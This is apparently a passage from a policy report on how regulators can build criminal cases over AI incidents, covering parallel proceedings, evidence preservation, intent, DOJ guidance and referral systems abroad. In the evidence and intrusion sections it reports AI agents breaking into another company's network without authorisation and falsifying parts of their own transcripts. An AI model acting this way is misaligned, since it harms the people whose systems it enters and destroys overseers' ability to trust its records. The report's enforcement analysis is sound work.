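American courts generally allow parallel civil and criminal proceedings unless the government acts in bad faith. The leading case, *United States v. Kordel* (1970), began when the Food and Drug Administration seized mislabelled health products. The agency sent the company written questions in the civil case while it was considering a prosecution. Prosecutors used a vice-president's answers to help convict two executives. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the vice-president could have refused to answer. It warned that the result might differ if officials had brought the civil case solely to collect criminal evidence, or had hidden that they were considering a prosecution.

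Ten years later, in *SEC v. Dresser Industries*, a federal appeals court let the Securities and Exchange Commission demand documents about suspicious foreign payments while a grand jury investigated the same payments. A grand jury is the panel of citizens that hears a federal prosecutor's evidence in secret and decides whether to charge. The judges thought the best time for a company to ask for a pause in the civil case was after an indictment, when it has to defend itself in both cases at once.

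*United States v. Stringer* (2008) concerned how much officials may conceal. SEC lawyers investigating the camera maker FLIR Systems shared their evidence with a prosecutor, and one asked court reporters not to mention the prosecutor's name in front of the defence. A trial judge dismissed the charges over this. The appeals court reinstated them, mainly because the SEC had warned every witness on a standard form that it might pass their answers to prosecutors, and its staff had not lied when asked.

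The government lost when prosecutors took over the civil case. In the case against Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, SEC staff had moved his deposition to another city and avoided certain questions to suit the prosecutors, without telling him that prosecutors were involved. In 2005 the judge excluded the deposition and threw out the perjury charges that rested on it.

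A regulator can give its file to prosecutors, but grand jury secrecy usually prevents them from sharing grand jury evidence in return without a court order. An AI oversight body that relies on prosecutors to finish the investigation may end up with nothing to support its own fine. It should keep collecting evidence, and give every witness a warning like the SEC's from the first day.

Parallel federal cases over AI will probably become more common. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

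### China's pollution thresholds

Lawmakers can also narrow the gap by changing what prosecutors have to prove. Before 2011, pollution was a crime in China only if it caused a major accident with heavy losses, deaths or injuries. Investigators had to show that the damage came from one factory's waste and not from another's upstream. A 2011 amendment required "serious" pollution instead of an accident, but nobody had defined "serious".

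The joint interpretation of June 2013 supplied the definition. Besides the three-tonne threshold for dumped hazardous waste, it covered releasing certain pollutants, such as heavy metals, at more than three times the legal limit, discharging toxic waste through a hidden pipe, and poisoning at least 30 people. An inspector with a weighbridge ticket or a water sample could now tell whether a case met the definition without tracing a fish kill or illness to its source.

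Under the interpretation, courts could also accept monitoring data from local environmental agencies as evidence once the provincial agency had approved it. A revised version in 2016 dropped the need for that approval.

Chinese courts had been handling roughly 20 pollution prosecutions a year. From July 2013 to October 2016, they concluded about 4,200 cases and convicted about 6,400 people, according to the Supreme People's Court. That is around 1,260 cases a year, more than sixty times the earlier rate.

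Other things changed at the same time. Severe smog over Beijing in January 2013 made pollution a national political issue, and the premier declared "war" on it in March 2014. Hebei province set up an environmental police force in 2013. A tougher Environmental Protection Law took effect in 2015. The interpretation also made it easier to prosecute officials whose neglect had allowed serious pollution, which gave officials a personal reason to call the police.

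The broader definition of 2011 produced no comparable jump in 2012, so the wider wording did little until numerical thresholds were added. The thresholds were the same everywhere, yet a few provinces, with Zhejiang well ahead, brought a very large share of the early cases, which must be due to local police and politics. The thresholds were probably necessary for the rise, but it is hard to believe they would have produced sixty times as many cases in a year without smog.

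Thresholds also shift enforcement toward violations that are easy to measure. Many defendants ran small electroplating workshops, where one waste water sample could show whether they had exceeded the limit.

No AI law has an equivalent of the three tonnes. A legislature could base one on acts that leave a dated record: releasing a model before finishing a test that the developer's own framework requires, reporting an incident more than 30 days late, or deleting its logs within a year. Prosecutors would then not need to prove that a skipped test nearly caused a catastrophe. They would still need to prove what somebody knew, unless the legislature removed that element too.

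### How AI evidence decays

The best evidence in an AI case may last only a few weeks, because logs are expensive to store and companies overwrite them. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while American federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. A written demand to preserve records takes little effort, and an employee who deletes logs after it arrives can hardly blame a routine policy.

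A developer may also replace a model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters several times between the incident and the trial, so an expert who tests the current version may not be testing the one involved in the incident. Even an independent team with unusual access may be unable to test the right model. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research who studied OpenAI's agents after the intrusion at Hugging Face reportedly could not run the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

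Repeating a test on the same model may give a different result, because most systems choose their words partly at random. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs, a defence expert who runs it 50 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and can truthfully tell the jury so. The state's expert would need about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The original log is much better evidence of what happened in the incident itself. Repeat runs are useful for showing how often the behaviour occurs, which affects how far the company can claim to have been surprised by it.

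But logs can be wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the OpenAI agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts assessed. The falsified parts were small, but a defence lawyer would still ask what else was false. The best answer is a second record that the agents couldn't alter, such as the victim's server logs.

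The report by Wijk and colleagues also shows how much a good scientific investigation can differ from a criminal one. The three of them spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. That was a reasonable way to learn a great deal quickly, but a prosecutor would have to get the originals, find the few dozen passages that matter, and call a human expert who had read them to testify.

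Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies suggest. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. A grand jury can demand the rest, and secrecy rules protect it until trial, when a judge can limit who sees it. It is harder to recover from an earlier mistake, when a regulator accepts a redacted copy and nobody records what was removed.

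Often no single employee of a large company knows all the relevant facts. One engineer might know that a test environment has a link to the internet, another that the safety filters are off, and a manager that a similar model once escaped. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. The bank had failed to report a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 at a time using several smaller cheques. Other courts have been sceptical, and in 2010 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the same approach in a civil fraud case. A prosecutor would much rather have an email showing that all three people knew all three facts.

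### When an AI agent breaks in

Intent is hardest to prove when no human chose the criminal act. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not look to the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, "as the statute exists today" for hacks by AI agents. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. Nobody at the AI companies is known to have told an agent to attack an outsider.

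Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But the law treats the two differently. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that an American company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. An AI system is not an employee and has no guilty mind to attribute to the company. Ohm accepts that AI systems fit badly with crimes that depend on human intent. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he asked lawmakers at the hearing to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

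Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, gave Johnson a different reply to Bailey. Kajunju argued that the first company whose agents broke into someone else's network could say it had no idea they would, but that nobody in the industry can say so after the second, third or fourth incident. This argument is persuasive about risk but weaker on the hacking law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers, which criminal lawyers would call recklessness, is different from knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer.

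One part of the law covers recklessness, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a company could face charges under it if it deliberately turned off safeguards and left a capable model connected to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. *AI Gone Rogue* cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student, Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through the early internet without further direction. Morris, however, wrote the program to get into other people's computers. His appeal was mainly about whether the damage also had to be deliberate, and whether he had entered without authorisation or, since he had accounts on some computers in the network, had only exceeded his permitted access. A developer that meant to keep its agents in a sealed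 test environment can argue that it did not intend the access, a defence Morris lacked. No court has yet ruled on the question, and an executive order of June 2026 that tells the attorney general to prioritise AI-assisted hacking does not change the elements of the crime.

Under current law, the strongest case would probably rest on what someone did after noticing the intrusion. For example, a manager might learn from an alert on Monday that an agent was inside another company's servers, and let it run until Thursday to finish the test. Whether failing to stop the agent amounts to intentional access is still arguable, but the prosecutor could at least show who decided to let it continue and that this person had known the facts since Monday.

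Slabe proposes a new offence that would not require prosecutors to prove intent. They would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Britain already has offences of this kind for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. The rule would give the company, which holds the evidence about its precautions, a strong reason to produce it. But a careful company might be convicted because its records were poor.

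British experience suggests keeping expectations modest. Failing to prevent bribery has been a crime there since 2011, and the big cases have mostly ended in deferred prosecution agreements. Skansen Interiors, the first company to put its precautions before a jury, was a small refurbishment firm that had stopped trading. It lost in 2018, but the judge imposed no penalty because it had no money. Slabe concedes that such offences rarely produce convictions and expects the benefit to come from changes in how companies behave.

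### The Justice Department's guidance of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for federal prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Under the nine-page memo, described in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, as they would in any other case.

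A prosecutor can prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. Under the usual definition, which the Supreme Court gave in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the accused must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A lab may have been wilfully blind if its managers expected the monitor on its agents to find something and turned it off so that the launch could go ahead. If the lab never thought to monitor its agents, it was perhaps negligent, which isn't enough to prove knowledge.

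Kajunju's argument fits this test better. A run of earlier incidents is good evidence that managers believed another was likely, which is half of the test. The investigator then has to find evidence of the other half, a deliberate step to avoid finding out, such as cancelling a review or telling staff to stop writing things down.

Under the guidance, companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, how they track risks, and how managers hear about incidents and respond. Telling an AI system to follow the law does not by itself prove that a compliance programme works. Prosecutors may give credit to a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct, especially if the company caught the problem early and reported it. The memo creates no new legal duties and does not bind state or county prosecutors.

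It also makes records of decisions to reduce safeguards unusually valuable as evidence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every such decision, with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it, because the record can defeat a claim of recklessness. If the record shows that someone warned of exactly what happened, it will support that claim. Either way, an inspector should ask for it early.

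### An inspector's first week

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. Hardly any of that analysis can be done in a week, so the first week should go to securing evidence that might disappear.

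How much of this an inspector can demand rather than request depends on their legal powers. In California, most of it would require a subpoena from the attorney general. If the purpose shifts from checking compliance to finding evidence of a crime, an American inspector may also need an ordinary search warrant to enter the premises.

| Day | What to do | Why a prosecutor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a written demand to stop automatic deletion and keep logs, staff messages and every model version involved | It saves the evidence and makes later deletion hard to excuse |
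| 1 | Call a prosecutor and agree who will question whom | Compelled answers or a hidden criminal inquiry could spoil the case |
| 2 | Copy the agent's complete logs, including its instructions and its use of tools, and record a digital fingerprint of each file | A court can check that nobody has altered the copy |
| 2 | Get matching records from the victim, the cloud host and the network provider | They expose gaps and false entries in the company's logs |
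| 3 | Have the company freeze the exact model, its settings, tools and safety filters | Experts for both sides can test the system that was actually running |
| 3 | Ask for the approval record for the test or release, including any safeguards that staff switched off and the reasons | It names the people who decided and what they thought might happen |
| 4 | Find the first alert, everyone who received it, and what they did until the agent stopped | It shows who knew while the conduct was still going on |
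| 4 | Collect earlier warnings and incident reports that reached the same people | They help to prove knowledge or wilful blindness |
| 5 | Interview engineers separately and voluntarily, with a warning that prosecutors may see their answers | The statements are more likely to survive a challenge |
| 6 | List every redaction and every request the company refused | A prosecutor can go straight to what is missing |
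| 7 | Write down each element of the suspected crime beside the evidence for it | Empty spaces show what to look for next, or that a fine is the better course |

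## Getting a prosecutor to take the case

A regulator can send a prosecutor a complete file and learn two years later that there will be no charges. Between 1982 and 2002, prosecutors turned down more than half of OSHA's referrals. The refusal rate is only slightly lower in newer figures, which cover regulatory crime as a whole.

### Why prosecutors decline

Motivans (2025), in *Federal Justice Statistics, 2023*, counted 2,768 suspects in regulatory matters that federal prosecutors concluded in fiscal 2023. Prosecutors declined to charge 47.5 percent of them, compared with 26.3 percent of suspects across all crimes. Without immigration cases, which prosecutors almost never decline, the overall rate would be about 35 percent, still lower than the rate for regulatory matters.

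Federal prosecutors record a reason each time they decline a case. The Executive Office for United States Attorneys' *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report* gives the totals for fiscal 2025. Its regulatory category includes environmental and workplace safety crimes, but also customs violations, counterfeiting and money laundering.

| Recorded reason | Regulatory offences | All offences |
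|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 909 (74%) | 18,032 (65%) |
| Federal priorities and resources | 155 (13%) | 3,205 (11%) |
| An alternative to federal prosecution is appropriate | 67 (5%) | 2,380 (9%) |
| Sent to another jurisdiction | 61 (5%) | 3,150 (11%) |
| Legally barred, suspect unavailable, or non-prosecution agreement | 41 (3%) | 1,132 (4%) |
| Total | 1,233 | 27,899 |

Results at trial suggest the worry about evidence is real. The 2023 figures from Motivans imply that about 42 percent of the regulatory defendants who went to trial on felony charges won, compared with 15 percent of defendants overall. But only about 60 regulatory defendants went to trial that year, so one or two failed cases with several defendants each could explain much of the gap.

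Still, "insufficient evidence" probably covers other reasons too. The lawyer who drops the case picks the category, and insufficient evidence is the easiest one to defend. ProPublica found that the Justice Department closed more than 23,000 criminal cases without prosecution in the first six months of the current administration, as it moved resources to immigration. Prosecutors cited priorities and resources for only 3,205 cases in the whole fiscal year. If the two counts cover the same files, priorities can be the official reason for at most 14 percent of the six-month closures. Nearly 11,000 of the closures came in February 2025 alone. Many of the files may have been old and weak, but weak cases don't usually all come to light at once.

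Prosecutors also have less time than they used to. Wiggins (2026), in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers*, reported that more than half of the 85,645 new federal prosecutions in 2025 concerned immigration, while white-collar prosecutions fell to their lowest level in at least four decades. A new AI oversight body would be asking white-collar prosecutors for help.

A low maximum sentence makes a hard case even less attractive. The OSHA crime carries at most six months in prison, while wire fraud carries up to 20 years and may take no longer to prepare. Fines are less of an obstacle than the OSHA statute suggests, since a general sentencing law raises the maximum for a deadly violation to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, according to Schwartz and Conn, two lawyers who write for employers. They also note that the crime applies only to "employers", and that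 a court held in 1992 that a company officer counts as one only if their role is so complete that they are, in effect, the company. Nobody at a large firm fits that description, so the prosecutor is left with a corporate defendant, which can't go to prison. A future AI offence that applied only to "the developer" would have the same gap.

The official list has no category for unfamiliar law or technology. An assistant US attorney who handles gun and drug cases can judge another in an afternoon. The same attorney might need a week to learn what the tests measured before judging whether a developer's safety summary was false. A busy prosecutor who was still confused could easily record the problem as a lack of evidence.

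In 2023, the median time from a prosecutor receiving the file to making a decision was 37 days for regulatory suspects charged in federal district court and 691 days for those declined. A regulator that has heard nothing for six months therefore has reason to worry that the prosecutor will decline. It also can't put off its own case until the prosecutor answers, because it could miss a legal deadline. OSHA, for example, has six months from a violation to issue a citation.

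### China's deadlines

Governments have tried several ways of getting more cases across to prosecutors, and each suits a different cause of loss.

| Remedy | What the rule requires | The loss it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines (China) | The agency and the police each decide within days | Files that sit on a desk |
| Article 402 (China) | Prison for officials who corruptly keep a case back | Bribery and favours |
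| Reverse transfer (China) | Prosecutors send dropped cases back for a fine | Offenders who escape both punishments |
| Article 40 (France) | Officials must report crimes they learn about | Agencies that prefer to settle quietly |
| Joint review (US) | Agency and prosecutors look at the same cases together | Weak files and unfamiliar law |
| Lent lawyers (US) | Agency lawyers work as prosecutors | Lack of time and expertise |

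In 2001, China's State Council set deadlines for agencies to transfer suspected crimes to the police. An agency that suspects a crime assigns at least two officers to check the facts and write a report. The head of the agency then has three days to approve or refuse the transfer. If the head approves, the file must reach the police within 24 hours. If the head refuses, the reasons must be recorded. The police have three days to open a case or explain in writing why they won't. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the rules in English.

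If the police refuse, the agency has three days to ask them to reconsider, or it can go straight to the procuratorate. The police must answer that request within three days, and the agency then has three more days to take the case to the procuratorate. Even a contested case should therefore reach a prosecutor within about 16 days of the officers' report. American regulators have no comparable right to an answer.

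But the deadlines produced few pollution transfers in their first twelve years, partly because the first deadline starts running only when officers submit their report. No rule limits how long they may spend checking the facts before that, so an agency can avoid missing any deadline by never writing the report. Transfers rose after the numerical thresholds of 2013.

The penalties might also lead a cautious official to conclude that it is safer never to call a violation a crime than to do so and transfer the case late. The head of an agency that transfers a case late can receive a formal demerit immediately. If the agency never transfers the case, or imposes a fine instead, its superiors first circulate a criticism and order it to correct the mistake. The demerit follows only if the agency still refuses.

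Chinese agencies used to need evidence that a case met the threshold for prosecution, such as a sum of money, before they had to transfer it. Sometimes only the police have the powers to find that evidence. The State Council's *Provisions on transferring criminal cases amended* (2020) changed this for intellectual property cases. An agency should now transfer a case if it reasonably suspects a crime and needs police measures to find out whether the case meets the threshold. This change is worth copying for AI, because an oversight body that has a suspicious incident report, and no power to search a server, is in much the same position.

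### Article 402 and reverse transfer

Article 402 of China's Criminal Law applies to law-enforcement officials who bend the rules for private ends and fail to transfer a case when they should. They face up to three years in prison in serious circumstances, and three to seven years if the consequences are serious. The procuratorate's 2006 guidelines extend this to managers who hold back cases for their office's benefit, for example to collect the fine.

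Chinese legal scholars have long said that prosecutors rarely charge officials with failing to transfer criminal cases to the police. Prosecutors have to prove that the original case was a crime, that the official knew it should go to the police, and that the motive was improper. An official who fails to transfer a case out of laziness or timidity commits no offence. Although the law has been in force since 1997, it did little to increase pollution transfers before 2013.

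Reverse transfer, by which prosecutors send dropped cases back to the regulator, has deadlines too. Under the December 2024 guideline, prosecutors who drop a case have three working days to hand the file to the department that reviews it, China Daily reported. A letter recommending a penalty must set out the facts, the evidence and any property prosecutors have seized or frozen. The regulator has 90 days to reply in writing. If it ignores the letter, or refuses to act without good reason, prosecutors must press it to correct this.

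In May 2025 the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the foreign exchange regulator published six example cases. In *Typical cases on reverse transference between administrative law enforcement and criminal justice* (2025), prosecutors found that people who had only lent their accounts to illegal currency traders were not criminally liable, because they lacked the necessary intent. In three of the cases, prosecutors also concluded that illegal trading deserved an administrative penalty whether or not it made a profit.

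These are selected examples, so they don't show how often regulators follow the prosecutors' advice. The procedure would still suit AI cases. Many of them will probably fail because prosecutors can't prove intent, which most fines don't require.

### France's duty to report

Article 40 of France's Code of Criminal Procedure requires any public authority or civil servant who learns of a crime in the course of their duties to inform the public prosecutor without delay and send all the relevant documents. Because it covers all of government, an AI oversight body in France would not need a referral clause in its own statute. Ministers have used it to make referrals about Grok, xAI's chatbot.

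If prosecutors close a case despite having identified a suspect, Article 40-2 requires them to tell the authority that reported it and give their legal or practical reasons. Article 40-3 lets whoever reported the facts appeal to a more senior prosecutor.

Article 40's main weakness is that it sets no penalty for an official who stays silent. Superiors can discipline the official, but they may be the people who preferred silence. France also publishes no regular national count of these reports, so nobody can say how many crimes officials learned about and did not report. Article 40 probably works best as protection for an official who already wants to report something, because no minister can lawfully order them not to.

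France has a stricter arrangement for market abuse, such as insider dealing. After its constitutional court ruled in 2015 that the markets regulator and the criminal courts could not both punish the same insider dealing, legislators required the regulator and the national financial prosecutor to consult before either brings charges. If both want the case, the chief prosecutor at the Paris appeal court decides between them. This would also prevent two authorities from fining a company without co-ordinating, as happened in the Volkswagen case. The drawback is that each case gets only one kind of punishment, and officials must choose early, when they know least about the case.

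### Joint review and lent lawyers

In December 2015, the US Labor and Justice Departments signed an agreement on workplace deaths, promising to share information, train each other's staff and meet regularly. At the same time, the Justice Department moved these cases to its environmental crimes lawyers. Under the arrangement, the two departments consider prosecution for every alleged wilful violation that killed a worker, according to *Supervisors Be Warned* (2024), an article by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers.

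ALJ Home Improvement, a New York roofing contractor, received more than two dozen wilful citations between 2019 and 2023, and two of its workers died in falls. In 2023, federal prosecutors charged the owner after a referral from OSHA. The Labor Department continued its civil case in the meantime. It won a settlement and a court order that required the owner to take extra safety measures, which gave workers some protection whatever happened in the criminal case.

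The AFL-CIO's running total of prosecutions under OSHA's statute is a rough measure of what changed. It rose by 22 between fiscal 2014 and the federation's 2021 edition, then by 27 up to the edition that used 2023 data, and by only seven after that. The agreement was in place for nearly all of this time, so its existence can't explain the changes in pace. Such an agreement seems to help only when officials want to use it. The total grew fastest while the Labor Department's chief lawyer, Seema Nanda, was publicly promoting criminal enforcement, though some of the cases must have begun earlier. The federation now reports no referrals since January 2025.

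An agency's promises about referral should be checked against its referral counts. Schwartz and Conn wrote, some forty years after the 1970 act, that OSHA and Labor Department officials had told them off the record that the agency now referred every wilful violation that killed a worker. OSHA found about 59 such violations a year between 1982 and 2002, but counted only 10 to 14 referrals a year from 2008 to 2012. Unless deadly wilful violations had become far rarer, OSHA was not referring all of them.

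Agencies can go further than reviewing cases with prosecutors and lend them lawyers. Federal law allows the attorney general to appoint an agency's lawyers as special assistant US attorneys, who prosecute cases while the agency usually keeps paying them. The Social Security Administration has lent lawyers this way since 2003 to prosecute benefit fraud, much of it involving sums too small to interest a busy prosecutor, and credits them with hundreds of convictions. The EPA also has lawyers who prosecute cases this way.

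Lending a lawyer to the prosecutor's office removes two common reasons for declining a case, since the office gets free labour and someone who knows the technical law. It doesn't fix weak evidence or a six-month maximum sentence, and the US attorney still decides which cases go ahead. Grand jury secrecy also bars the lawyer from sharing what they learn with the agency for use in its civil case. An AI office with only three lawyers would have to think hard before lending one on those terms.

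### Boeing and the loss of a case after the charge

A case can fail even after a prosecutor has accepted it, filed a charge and obtained an admission. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the flight-control system behind two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The same day, it filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing accepted responsibility. Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and the victims' families, and to run a programme to prevent fraud.

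The victims' families had been told in February 2020 that there was no criminal investigation, when in fact there was one. The department later apologised. A federal judge in Texas ruled that prosecutors had broken the law by not consulting the families, but that he had no power to change the agreement. In 2023 an appeals court agreed that courts can't rewrite such deals and found the families' challenge premature. The only employee ever charged, a technical pilot, had been acquitted by then.

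On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a chronology of the case, records what followed:

- May 2024: the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce its anti-fraud programme.
- July 2024: Boeing agreed to plead guilty.
- December 2024: the judge rejected the plea deal, largely over how the parties would choose an independent monitor.
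- May 2025: with a trial weeks away, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, which meant asking the judge to dismiss the charge.
- November 2025: the judge dismissed it.

Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor. Boeing will spend part of that money on improving itself, and $444.5 million goes to the estates of the dead, an average of about $1.3 million each. Payments were about to begin in September 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026).

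The families went back to the appeals court and lost again on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had released the department from the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. It also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called the challenge too early in 2023 and too late in 2026. In April, the families asked the full court to hear the case (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

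The department had an argument for settling. A trial might have ended in an acquittal, as the pilot's did, and left the families without a new fund. Some families accepted the deal, and prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. But Boeing had already broken one agreement, and the second again spared it a conviction. Apart from the money, the new terms were lighter than those of the plea deal they replaced.

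Boeing's case was unusually long, but settlements without a conviction are common. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted 34 corporate criminal matters that the department resolved in 2025. Of these, 21 ended in guilty pleas and 13 in a non-prosecution agreement, a deferred prosecution agreement or a declination.

An AI oversight body can't veto a settlement, but it can ask prosecutors for a say in the terms before anyone signs. Boeing's experience suggests what to ask for. Boeing was charged with fraud, so the promise it broke was to run an anti-fraud programme, but the panel came off because workers had left out the bolts that held it. A developer that lied about its safety tests should have to promise to improve the tests as well as report them honestly. The agreement should name an independent monitor who reports to the regulator as well as to prosecutors, and say what happens after a breach.

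### What a good referral contains

China's rules require a transfer file to contain at least the formal referral, a report on the investigation, an inventory of the seized items, any laboratory or expert findings, and other relevant documents. A file could contain all of these and still not make clear to a prosecutor what the crime was, so a good referral opens with a page or two that a lawyer who knows nothing about AI can follow.

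Take the invented company that told a state office that its model had refused to help with biological weapons in every test. The opening page would name the person who signed the letter, quote the false sentence, and set beside it the message in which that person received the real results. It would then name the crime, which in New York might be filing a false document with a public office. The rest of the file should include:

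- the evidence for each element of the crime, with the weakest element marked
- other charges that the facts might support, and the maximum sentence for each
- the date on which the time limit for charges runs out, and the dates on which the company's logs will expire
- a list of witnesses, showing who answered voluntarily, who was compelled, and what warning each received
- a plain explanation of the technology, and the name of an expert who is willing to testify
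- the original records, with their digital fingerprints and a list of every redaction
- anything that helps the defence, such as an official's email telling the company that its report looked fine
- what the agency can lend, such as a lawyer, an engineer or the cost of repeating the tests

Agencies are most tempted to leave out the material that helps the defence. Prosecutors will find it anyway or learn of it from the company's lawyers, and will then trust the rest of the file less. American prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that favours the accused.

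The agency should explain why the case matters in terms a prosecutor can use. A jury has little reason to care that a company "broke section 4 of its safety framework," but jurors understand lying, as in "The company told the state that its model was safe when it knew otherwise."

### What to ask for after a refusal

The agency should ask for the reason in writing, even where no law requires one. The right follow-up then depends on the answer.

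| Reason for the refusal | What the agency should ask for |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Which element is missing, and whether a particular document, witness or test would change the decision |
| Low maximum sentence | Whether the facts support a charge of false statements, obstruction or fraud |
| Unfamiliar technology | A meeting between the prosecutor and the agency's engineers |
| No time, or other priorities | A lent lawyer, or a handover to a specialist unit or a state or county prosecutor |
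| A fine is enough | Written confirmation that the agency may proceed, and the return of any evidence that secrecy rules don't cover |

The agency should also ask a senior prosecutor to review the decision. China and France give agencies a formal route for this. In the United States the review is a favour, so an agency should ask for it only in its most important cases.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Enforcement Vacuum Opens a Strategy Window for Defendants* (2026) notes that a later US attorney can reverse a refusal to prosecute. The agency should therefore keep the evidence until the time limit for charges expires, and ask prosecutors not to promise the company anything that would prevent a successor from bringing the case.

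Regulators can sometimes back their orders with the threat of jail without involving a prosecutor. OSHA fined a Nebraska roofing contractor for failing to protect workers from falls. When the contractor ignored the citations, the Labor Department's own lawyers asked a federal appeals court to enforce them. The contractor ignored the court too. In September 2023, according to Seyfarth Shaw, a court-appointed official ordered the contractor's arrest for failing to appear at a hearing, and the court released the contractor only after they agreed to stop all business until there was a safety plan.

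## Local interests and political pressure

Some cases fail despite strong evidence because the officials handling them depend on people who want the cases dropped. Scholars call it local protectionism when local officials shield firms that bring their area revenue, jobs or prestige. Researchers have measured it closely in China, where the government has repeatedly changed who pays and supervises regulators and judges, allowing comparisons of places before and after a change.

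### How it works in China

For decades, a Chinese county's environmental bureau answered to both the city's environmental bureau, which gave it professional guidance, and the county government, which set its budget and chose its leaders. County leaders needed taxes and jobs from local factories, and economic growth helped them win promotion. Their county also got all the income from a dirty factory but bore only part of the harm, because smoke drifts into neighbouring counties.

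In May 2010, the government of Guzhen county, in Anhui province, removed six environmental officials, including the bureau chief, after the bureau inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days. The county argued that the inspections were driving away investment, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality*. To attract a plant owned by Laoganma, a famous sauce maker, a local government in Guiyang took over the cost of controlling the firm's pollution and signed a contract restricting environmental enforcement (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023, *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*).

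A bureau would still have faced local pressure after sending its file to the police. The local police chief is often a deputy mayor, and the local people's congress, which is under the same Communist Party committee, elects the chief prosecutor. Until a reform that began in 2014, local governments also controlled the courts' budgets and judges' promotions. *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Supreme People's Court surveyed local judges just before the reform, and 68 percent named local protectionism as the major reason for biased rulings. The same local leaders could therefore stop a case at referral, at the prosecutor's office or at trial.

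### The Sanlu milk case

Sanlu, a dairy company in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, sold cheap infant formula made partly from milk that suppliers had watered down. The suppliers added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, so that the milk would pass protein tests. Melamine can cause kidney stones and kidney failure in infants. The dates below come from China Daily's *Sanlu lied, hidding facts for months* (2008), which reported the findings of a central government investigation, and from Zhao and Lim's *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (2008).

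| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Sanlu starts receiving complaints about sick infants |
| June 2008 | Sanlu's tests find melamine |
| August 2 | Sanlu tells the city government; Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owns 43 percent of Sanlu, learns of the problem and pushes for a recall, which local officials block |
| September 5 | Fonterra tells the New Zealand government, which alerts Beijing |
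| September 8 | A newspaper in Gansu, another province, reports a cluster of infants with kidney stones |
| September 9 | The city reports the contamination to higher authorities |
| September 11 | Sanlu admits the contamination and recalls the formula |

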